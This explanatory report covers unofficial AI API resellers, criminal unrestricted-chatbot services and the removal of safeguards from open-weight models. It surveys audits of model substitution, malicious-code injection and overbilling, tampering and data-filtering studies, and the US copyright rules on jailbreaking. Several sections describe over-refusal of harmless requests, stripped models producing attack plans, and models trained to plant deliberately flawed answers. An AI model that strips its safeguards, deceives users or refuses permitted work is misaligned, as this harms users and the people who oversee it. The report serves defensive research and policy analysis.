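
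Lin, Wan and colleagues tested answers from nine sellers that offered GPT-5. For five sellers, the test classified at least 89% of the answers as GPT-5's, compared with 97% for OpenAI itself. For the other four, the figures were 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. A seller in the middle of that range may send some requests to the real model and others elsewhere, so a few trial questions could easily reassure a customer.

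Wu and colleagues bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, much newer models than those in the other audits. They flagged seven of the ten sellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and they hadn't chosen the sellers at random, so a higher price is only weak reassurance.

The same team repeated its tests 11 to 18 days later and again flagged six of the original nine sellers, along with two it had not flagged before. One of those two charged the official price. Its service sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, so part of its traffic may have gone to an older model.

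A dishonest seller can still pass this test. In simulations where a substitute model supplied a quarter of the answers, the test caught every case when the substitute was much weaker, but only 4% when it was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra. None of the audits can prove which model a seller ran, because changed instructions or settings can also change the answers.

### How the answers differ

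In the audit of shadow APIs, the largest drop in accuracy involved a model that the identity test had recognised as the one advertised, Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three sellers' answers matched that model most closely, although one seller's match was noticeably looser. On questions from a medical licensing exam, Google's official service scored 83.82%, while the three sellers' versions averaged about 37%. On a legal test, the sellers were 40 to 43 points behind. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but the sellers' results were so similar that the cause may have been the same for all three. A customer with a medical question would suffer the same harm whether the seller had swapped the model or only changed its settings.

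Users may not notice on easier tasks that a seller has substituted a different model. A model that one seller offered as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. When tested separately, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93% on a set of difficult science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. On competition mathematics, it scored 3.33%, compared with 14.44% for GPT-4o-mini.

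Wu and colleagues found even larger gaps at two sellers. One seller's Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official version got them all right. The researchers had picked questions that the official models get right and cheaper models tend to miss, so the gap on everyday requests would probably be smaller.

Sellers can also refuse more or less than the official service does, so a customer who wants an unlocked model may get a stricter one. In the second round of Wu and colleagues' tests, one seller's Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official version refused one. Another seller disabled the researchers' access keys after the model refused a request for safety reasons. Zhang's team tried several known jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1. The most effective jailbreak scored 0.90 on the official service and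 about 0.67 through each of the three sellers. A weaker or badly configured model may fail to understand a disguised request, which would be consistent with the accuracy losses that jailbreaks cause.

These audits tested access to named models, not versions advertised as unrestricted. They do show that unofficial access isn't necessarily looser access.

### What a seller can read, keep and change

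Encryption protects a message on its way to the seller and again on its way to the developer, but the seller decrypts it in between. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the prompt, the answer and all inputs and outputs of an agent's tools are readable on the seller's system. With a coding agent, these can include source code and passwords. A customer can't detect a seller that stores all of this while returning correct answers, and Wu and colleagues didn't try to measure such storage.

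Some operators abuse this position. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid services, bought on sites such as the Chinese marketplace Taobao, and 400 free ones. One paid service and eight free ones, about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into their answers. Seventeen touched the researchers' decoy login details for Amazon's cloud service, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet set up for the test.

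Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers from their 20 sellers. The two results are compatible. If 2.1% of sellers insert malicious code, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time:

(1 − 0.021)^20 ≈ 0.65

Wu and colleagues also sent only short, separate requests without passwords or working tools, and some attacks may need these. Two of the services that Liu, Shou and colleagues tested sent malicious code only when certain conditions were met, so a brief test would be less likely to find it.

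An honest seller can still expose its customers, because it may buy access from someone else or run faulty software. Liu, Shou and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy services and recorded other people's traffic passing through them. The traffic included 440 coding sessions containing 99 sets of login details, and 401 sessions were already running with approval prompts turned off. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers released infected versions of LiteLLM, a program for connecting to many models. These versions stole login details and cryptocurrency wallets.

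With the prompts off, an agent may carry out an altered instruction before the user sees it. Wu and colleagues told the models not to use any tools, but four sellers returned a total of 30 requests to use one. A technical fault is a likely explanation, because the tool was a harmless placeholder, 24 of the requests came from one seller, and none appeared in the second round. Even so, an agent program that accepts such requests without checking them lets the seller decide what happens on the computer.

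The seller also controls the bill. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. For one question that OpenAI counted as 36 input tokens, three sellers reported more than 4,400. They may have added hidden instructions to the request or inflated the count. One of them charged for the extra tokens, and the researchers couldn't check whether the other two did. In the audit by Lin, Wan and colleagues, eight of ten sellers charged exactly what their published prices implied, one overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%.

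### Criminal services

Some sellers advertise unrestricted chatbots on criminal forums. The product may be an open-weight model without refusals under a new name, as WormGPT's sellers claimed theirs was, or access to a hosted model through somebody else's account. The seller may also take the money and deliver nothing, or deliver an ordinary chatbot that still refuses. The forum listings counted in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* show what people offer for sale, but not whether it works. A customer who has paid for help with a crime is unlikely to report being cheated.

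In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' access keys to produce illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites, used them to reach Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models, and resold the access. Microsoft took the network, Storm-2139, to court. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users who generated images with them. Microsoft alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

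Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the judge let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four defendants who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against a person in Illinois because criminal proceedings might follow, but kept the right to revive them.

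The complaint also named seven users as defendants. Four had allegedly made harmful images. The other three did not appear to have produced anything that broke Microsoft's terms, but Microsoft sued them because they had allegedly used the network's stolen access knowingly. Someone who bought suspiciously cheap access without knowing where it came from would be in a different position, though their ignorance might be hard to prove.

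The sellers lost their website and some of their anonymity. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others published the lawyers' names and personal information. The customers whose keys had leaked lost control of accounts they were paying for. Such keys attract heavy use, and in experiments by Liu, Shou and colleagues, one leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million tokens. The images also depicted celebrities who were not involved in the sellers' or customers' decisions.

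It is unclear how the case ended. The court's early orders were preliminary, so no trial had tested the allegations. In February 2025, Microsoft was still preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. Microsoft credits the seizure with disrupting the group and deterring its members. The infighting supports the claim of disruption, but it doesn't show whether the members stopped or moved to another service.

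## What can developers still protect?

The developer of a hosted model can keep defending it after release. It can see an attack, fix the weakness that allowed it, ban the account or take the model down. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these powers by publishing the weights, so it has to decide beforehand whether the model would be acceptable with every safeguard removed. Researchers tampered with 21 open-weight models and weakened refusals in all of them. Models that never learned dangerous material have resisted tampering for much longer.

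### Two sets of assumptions

The developer of a hosted model assumes that an attacker can type anything but can't change the weights or switch off the filters. The developer also assumes it will see what the attacker types. A safeguard can therefore fail without disaster if the developer notices and responds in time.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Four months later it published gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which has since been downloaded more than 3 million times in a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have withdrawn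 the faulty one.

The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that the attacker holds the file, has unlimited time and works unobserved. Anyone can switch off a filter supplied with the model. Casper and colleagues add that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in the weights, so a developer can only hope to make removal difficult. The developer of a hosted model can limit misuse by monitoring, patching and banning users, but the developer of an open-weight model has to do so when deciding whether to publish.

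Some hosted models fall in between, because their developers let customers fine-tune them. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the same fine-tuning attack worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and on OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. Removing the safeguards from one commercial hosted model this way took ten examples and a few dollars, according to CTC Sentinel. But the hosting company can still inspect the examples, decline the job or delete the altered copy, and everyone else keeps using the original.

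### How a hosted model's defences add up

In the tests that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described, attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each one had a chance of about 6.7%:

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067

Such an attacker would need about 15 attempts on average, and the failed ones would all pass through the provider's computers. Suppose that account monitoring notices one failed attempt in five and that the provider then closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is:

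0.067 ÷ (0.067 + 0.933 × 0.2) ≈ 0.26

The attacker now fails about three times in four, even though the refusals and filters are no better than before. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the real benefit is probably smaller because a banned attacker can open another account. There is no benefit when the model runs on a private computer, because the developer cannot see the failed attempts.

Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. A disguised question that fools the model may also fool a filter reading the same text, but account monitoring can draw on the user's earlier conversations.

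When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can block it for every user at once. The developer can also add the technique to the tests it runs on later models, as OpenAI does. Some developers pay for private reports through bug bounties, a practice borrowed from software security. The payment gives the finder a reason to report the jailbreak instead of selling it.

A hoarded jailbreak keeps working for its finder and anyone else who discovers it. The finder has a reason to use it sparingly, since every use adds to the provider's records, but a serious crime might need only one use. Hoarding may also do the public more harm as models improve. Anthropic's researchers found that the strongest models lose little of their ability when jailbroken. A developer that can see the results but not the technique may have to use a broader filter, which will block more harmless requests.

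With an open-weight model, a report can improve only the next release. Copies already in circulation stay as they are.

### Refusals that did not survive

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models' refusals withstand tampering, which here means changing a model's weights or internal signals in a way that weakens its safeguards. The team, led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, all with about 8 billion weights or fewer.

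The team tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method, because a defence that survives one attempt may fail against a stronger one. It counted only results in which the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, since a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge is of little use to an attacker. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing.

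Every model scored above 0.74 under the most damaging kind of tampering. Those with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of these, an official Mistral model, had already scored 0.64 before tampering. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened refusals, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents can unintentionally weaken its refusals.

Five of the 21 models had extra training intended to resist tampering. The most resistant, trained with a method called TAR, had a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended version's. But before any tampering, it answered only about 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, versus about 45% for the undefended version. The team also applied seven published defences to three models, and none resisted the whole range of tampering while keeping the model's abilities.

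Some defences did work against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps (small adjustments of the weights) with only 2% of the examples harmful. One of them, Booster, cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after careful tuning. It might therefore protect against accidental damage, or against someone who gives up early.

Brief trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size offered no protection there. But the study covered only refusals, and a developer can also limit what the model knows.

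### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents for removal, and in one version a small AI model reviewed some of those documents and restored the ones it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects.

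The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

This is the strongest result for any defence of open weights discussed here, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and a determined group could easily use more computing power. The models were also small, and the team did not train them to compete with the best of their size.

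A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the model the relevant passage, it answered questions about the passage well. A further defence reduced this ability, but nothing they tried withstood supplied passages and fine-tuning together. The researchers point out that someone who can already find the passage gains less from the model, since that person could read it directly.

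Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it works when a developer removes a whole scientific field, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. Hacking knowledge is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results also depend on the details. One study found the filtering ineffective when applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss, so it is not a reliable reason to expect those models to be ignorant of biological weapons.

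### Answers that attackers can't trust

Mark Russinovich of Microsoft has tried to make successful attacks less useful instead of preventing them. In *Fool's Gold* (2026), he trained models to behave almost normally until someone edits out their refusals. After that, they answer dangerous requests fluently but often get a critical detail wrong. Nothing in the answer shows which detail is false, and checking every one takes a lot of work.

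He tested the defence on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards, and seven met the targets he had set beforehand. The table covers five of the seven. It gives the share of their answers that were judged in the study to have a fatal flaw after an attack had removed the models' refusals.

| Model | With the defence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 2% |
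| gpt-oss-20b | 73% | 45% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 10% |

An attacker who asks many times and compares the answers can recover some of the truth. With 64 answers per request, this yielded a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests with Qwen3-14B, 6 with Gemma and 15 with another Qwen model. A second source of information also weakens the defence. In one such test, the share of flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. Only 6.8% of the answers were fully usable, though, compared with 15.4% from a stripped model that had never had the defence.

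The defence also fails completely if the attacker can get an undefended copy of the same model, so a developer would have to apply it before the model's first release. Russinovich used public models as stand-ins, and those models remain unprotected. The defence has no effect on jailbreaks, which don't change the weights.

Some of the flawed answers could be dangerous, since a wrong step in a chemical procedure can injure the person following it or their neighbours. Russinovich writes that safe deployment would need closer supervision of the false content than he achieved. The falsehoods also spread to harmful subjects outside the training material. A security tester or novelist who removes refusals for a lawful reason could therefore receive confident errors that the original developer planted and hid much like a backdoor.

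### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing weights, a developer has to judge the model by what a stripped copy could do. To calculate the safety gap, Dombrowski and colleagues first estimated a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on test questions × share of dangerous requests answered

A model's score is its accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it answers, and the safety gap is the stripped model's score minus the original's. For the Llama 3 models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology rose from about 55% with 1 billion weights to about 85% with 405 billion. Most of the originals answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while stripped versions answered up to 95%. If stripping raised that share from 5% to 95%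 in both the smallest and largest models, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest.

The 0.50 figure for the small model is too high. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same questions, so a score of 55% may reflect very little knowledge. The gap therefore probably widens more steeply with model size than it does in these figures. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only a proxy, because the questions themselves are harmless and the two numbers come from different tests.

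They measured only Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are now old. More recent figures cover compliance or correctness rather than the whole gap. In Hadley's 2026 pilot, the two stripped models answered at least 89% of the harmful requests. The quality of such answers varied widely among Russinovich's undefended models, with a fatal flaw in 45% of gpt-oss-20b's answers and 2% of Gemma's.

A small safety gap also doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the original may have had few safeguards to remove. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that repeating a request a few times was enough to overcome the refusals.

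Before releasing its open-weight models, OpenAI used its own training tools to make the larger one as dangerous as it could in biology, chemistry and hacking. It concluded that the altered model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in any of these areas. It also found that, on most tests of biological ability, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

The first of these tests is more useful, because few attackers have OpenAI's tools. The comparison is a weaker safeguard, because if every developer compares its model only with those already available, each release can seem to add little danger while the total keeps rising. A test also covers only the attacks known when it is run, and people will keep altering the file for years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that researchers still don't know how to rigorously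 estimate a tampered model's worst behaviour.

Hadley wrote in CTC Sentinel in July 2026 that no major laboratory publishing open weights had said publicly whether its newest large models resist the removal of refusals.

### How long a limit on hosted models lasts

Limits on a hosted model matter less once people can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long this takes for hacking ability. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, then looked for closed models with similar results.

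| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated attack | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months |

AISI estimates overall that the open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated attack, so its lag there may be longer, but AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. On wider measures of ability, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap at about a year.

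The 4 to 7 months is also how long open models took to catch up with closed models released by February 2026. In April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and it warns that its estimate can't predict how soon open models will repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a later joint test with its American counterpart, CAISI, suggests that they had not done so by July. The Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 11 but far behind the best American models with 28.5. In a separate test, the American models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

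The researchers switched off the American models' safeguards for this comparison. With those safeguards on, a criminal may get more out of a weaker model that doesn't refuse. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

Limits on hosted models therefore give defenders time. AISI describes the gap as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Four months is short for a hospital or a local council that updates its computers once a year. Once open models catch up, a limit on the older ability protects much less but still causes refusals for security staff, so developers have reason to relax it.

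Hosted safeguards may also widen the window. Some developers train models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. If the stronger model refuses to write attacks, the new model can't learn that skill from its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking, though other differences in training could also explain it.

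### Who pays for the protection

When a developer tightens a safeguard, the change also affects people who never tried to get around it. It is harder to show that jailbreakers cause the tightening, because models have also become more capable, and a developer would probably restrict a stronger model even if nobody had attacked the last one.

The figures show no obvious general rise in wrongful refusals. In Jordan's tests, after several years of public jailbreaking, leading models still refused very few of the easier harmless requests, though they refused far more of the hardest ones. With Opus 5, the filter was a bigger obstacle than the model. Developers can usually change a filter faster than they can retrain a model, so users would probably notice any reaction to a new jailbreak in the filter first.

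Hadley's pilot showed that merely claiming to be a researcher gets many more harmful requests answered, so developers have good reason to give such claims less weight. Campbell's student defenders and the lawyers in Kucherenko's tests got more refusals when they explained who they were. One would expect this if developers had already started discounting such claims, but neither study compared models before and after a change. If models discount even honest explanations, developers can tell professionals from impostors only by checking identities, as verified access does. People who can't or won't prove who they are then get a stricter version of the model.

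Account bans are less informative. Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in early 2026, but its totals don't separate jailbreaks from other violations, so the increase may have other causes, such as spam.

Researchers can directly measure some drawbacks of protecting open-weight models. Everyone who downloads the model trained with TAR gets a much less knowledgeable assistant, including people who would never tamper with it. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of the main training documents, many of them harmless. General test scores didn't suffer, but a virologist using the filtered model would lose legitimate help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could keep the missing material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. The developer of a downloadable model can't do that.

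### Are safeguards on open weights futile?

Hardly anyone in this dispute claims that refusals can stop a determined person who has a model's weights, but people disagree about what follows from that. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 in computing costs.

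Hadley concludes that publishing a capable model may be an irreversible catastrophe, so developers should first test its resistance to modification, and companies that host modified models should have obligations too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that safeguards can be removed from open models but argues against restricting open weights, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards from hosted models too. It instead proposes measures such as new safety tests after a model is modified and liability for those who deploy modified models. However, the owner of a hosted model can delete a copy whose safeguards have been removed, which weakens the comparison. Liability for deployers also wouldn't cover someone who runs a modified model privately on a laptop.

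Others think that imperfect safeguards are still worth building. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that defences added after training withstand a couple of hundred steps of fine-tuning at best. But he was optimistic about reducing the risk, mainly because filtering training data had improved resistance about tenfold. The Singapore Consensus also expects a mixture of measures to help, but warns that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate power.

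The value of a protection depends largely on who has to do the work of removing it. One skilled producer can strip a model and publish the result, after which everyone else gets it free. Making the job ten times harder for that producer therefore delays the first stripped copy but doesn't make each later user work ten times harder. Current refusals seem to add very little delay, since Hadley and Russinovich both report that stripped versions of popular models appear within days. Filtering should add more, because somebody has to supply the missing knowledge as well as remove the refusals. Deception differs from both because the falsehoods remain in the stripped copy, so everyone who downloads it has to check the answers.

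Refusals also have benefits that tests with determined attackers don't measure. They still apply to everyone who uses the official copy, including a teenager who asks something reckless on impulse and wouldn't look for a modified version. That is a reason to keep them, but not to count them as protection when deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to publish.

In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers who broke every model they tested, still calls open-weight models essential to research and accountability. AISI's researchers need access to weights for part of their safety work. In 2024, a US government review concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. Open models have since become much more capable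 at hacking, so that conclusion needs checking against newer evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists how well defences for open-weight models work in the real world as a gap in the evidence. Much of the uncertainty is about scale. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights, whereas GLM-5.2 has 753 billion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Larger models may be able to infer the removed information from harmless text. To find out, researchers would have to train a model of that size on filtered data and then attack it.

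## What do contracts and the law allow, and is there an authorised route?

Jailbreaking a hosted model usually breaks the provider's terms, and removing a downloaded model's refusals may break its licence. Neither is clearly a crime in itself in the United States or the European Union, although what someone does with the unlocked system can be. Some professionals can avoid breaching a contract by asking the developer for looser safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity work.

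### Four ways to break a rule

A provider's terms are a contract with each account holder. A user who breaks them can lose the account, and the provider could in principle also sue. A model licence is the permission a developer gives others to copy, change and republish its weights, sometimes with conditions. Unlawful circumvention means breaking a technical lock on a copyrighted work, which US law can punish even if the person copies nothing. Unlawful use covers fraud, computer break-ins and other conduct that is illegal with any tool.

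| Kind of unlocking | Provider's terms | Model licence | Unlawful circumvention (US) | Unlawful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a hosted model | Usually broken | Not involved, because the user has no copy | Unlikely | Depends on what the user does with the answers |
| Running a modified model | Not involved on a private computer; a host or model hub may have its own rules | Depends on the licence | Unlikely | Depends on what the user does with the answers |
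| Using an unofficial seller | Often broken by the seller, and sometimes by the customer | Rarely involved | Unlikely with a working login; possible if someone hacks the login system | Likely if the access is stolen |
| Switching off an agent's checks | Usually not broken, because the developer supplies the setting | Not involved | Very unlikely | Possible if the agent damages someone else's system |

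Licences differ in what changes they allow. OpenAI's two open-weight models and many of Alibaba's Qwen models use Apache 2.0, a software licence that lets anyone change and republish the files if they keep the legal notices and mark what they changed. Meta's use policy for its recent Llama models forbids removing safety measures. Removing the refusals from a Qwen model therefore usually breaks no licence, but doing the same to Llama 3.3 probably breaks Meta's policy, even if the user is a court that wants accurate translations.

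A strict licence is also hard to enforce, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) says that nobody has conclusively settled whether copyright protects a model. If it doesn't, a developer would have to rely on contract law, and someone who got the file from a redistributor might argue that they never agreed to the contract.

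The woman with the private letters would probably break no rule if she removed the refusals from her copy of OpenAI's model and used it only to summarise her letters. If she jailbroke a hosted chatbot for the same purpose, she would risk losing her account.

### The exemption that researchers asked for

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, enacted in 1998, prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Such exemptions have allowed Americans to jailbreak their phones.

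In the round that ended in October 2024, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection for security researchers, and HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful output too, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. An existing exemption protects good-faith security research, but they feared it would not protect someone who showed that a model discriminates by race, because that is "trustworthiness" research rather than traditional security research.

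The petition had some official support. NTIA, the government agency that the Copyright Office must consult, favoured allowing the research, and the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress its value. The opponents included a trade group for app developers and the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The licensing organisations feared that the wording would cover any disc player with AI in it.

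The U.S. Copyright Office refused a proposed exemption for AI security research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office grants exemptions only when most of the evidence favours them, according to its final rule (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). The Register accepted that the research was important and probably fair use, but concluded that section 1201 wasn't preventing it.

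The Register's first reason was that the obstacles came from the companies' control of their own services. One research team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreaking study because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. An exemption from copyright law would not have restored the accounts. A lawyer for the opponents likewise said at the hearing that the Office can't protect researchers from liability for breaking a contract.

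Her second reason was that the researchers probably weren't circumventing anything in the legal sense. Section 1201 protects a measure only if a person needs to supply some information, or apply some process, to get access to the work. A password is the standard example. The Register considered three kinds of barrier:

- Login systems do count. But most of the district courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid login without permission isn't circumvention. Researchers who open a new account after a ban may break the terms, but they don't break section 1201. Hacking the login system could.
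- Limits on how many requests a user can send don't count, because they require the user to wait, not to supply anything. A user who waits is complying with them.
- Filters, standing instructions and trained refusals don't count either. Anyone can type anything, and a nearly infinite variety of prompts will produce an answer. The system processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

The Register added that safeguards do not clearly separate permitted uses from forbidden ones. In one study she cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though no one tried to evade them. In another, a set of filters blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests but also 2% to 5% of helpful ones. She thought a claim based on fine-tuning would be weak for a similar reason, since training on harmless examples can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

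Safeguards are therefore outside this law partly because they are so unreliable. If a developer put an unfiltered version of its model behind a separate login, that login would be much more like a lock, and breaking into that version could violate section 1201 as well as computer crime laws.

Supporters of the petition took the refusal as good news. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the Office clarified that common AI research techniques alone do not violate section 1201, and HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* gives a similar account. That reading is fair, but the Register repeatedly said that she was judging a thin record, and a court could disagree with her. She also wrote that her finding "is not an approval of this conduct".

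The decision covered only hosted services. Nobody had shown that section 1201 hindered research on open-weight models. The evidence suggested that it did not, because researchers had concentrated on Meta's open models, where nobody could close their accounts. The Office therefore never ruled on abliteration, but its reasoning about fine-tuning suggests that it would see removing refusals from a downloaded model the same way.

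### The next round

The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions were due in August 2026, and on 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office published the proposals it will consider, grouped into ten classes (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Supporters can then reply until 22 March.

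The Office intends to renew all but one of the existing exemptions, which should include the one for security research. Its summary of the new round doesn't list all ten classes, so it doesn't show whether AI research is among them. Supporters of a new petition would need different evidence from last time. They would have to find researchers who were stopped by section 1201 itself, rather than researchers who had lost their accounts or feared losing them.

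### What members of Congress saw

American lawmakers have taken more interest in modified models since April 2026. On 22 April, researchers from NCITE, the counterterrorism centre where Samuel Hunter works, let members of the House of Representatives type questions into several modified models at a closed meeting. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's report of the event. NCITE also showed how two models responded when asked to plan an attack on celebrations in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, and the one without them gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

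NCITE returned with seven laptops on 1 September and invited lawmakers, their staff and other federal employees. According to NCITE (2026), a staff member asked the model for an attack plan, then asked whether to carry it out, and the model said yes. Representative Don Bacon, whose district includes the centre, hadn't known that such models existed.

These sessions showed that the models comply, which nobody disputes. They didn't show whether the plans would have worked or contained anything a web search wouldn't turn up. NCITE also says that nobody, including the police, can trace a user's prompts. That is too strong, because investigators who seize the user's computer may find them.

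No bill aimed specifically at modified models seems to have followed. The closest is Representative August Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which would require the Department of Homeland Security to report every year on how terrorist groups use generative AI but wouldn't restrict anyone. The House passed it unanimously, according to his office's *Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act Passes the U.S. House*. The newsletter Control Plane notes that the bill had already cleared the Homeland Security committee in autumn 2025, so the April meeting can't have prompted it.

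A week after the April meeting, Garbarino and the chairman of the House's China committee announced an investigation of Chinese AI models, including open-weight ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) says the investigation is about the models' growing adoption, amid concern that Chinese companies are copying American models' abilities. Nearly half of new modified models are now based on Chinese ones, so any resulting restriction could affect producers of modified models. But the announcement presents the models' origin as the problem, not the removal of refusals.

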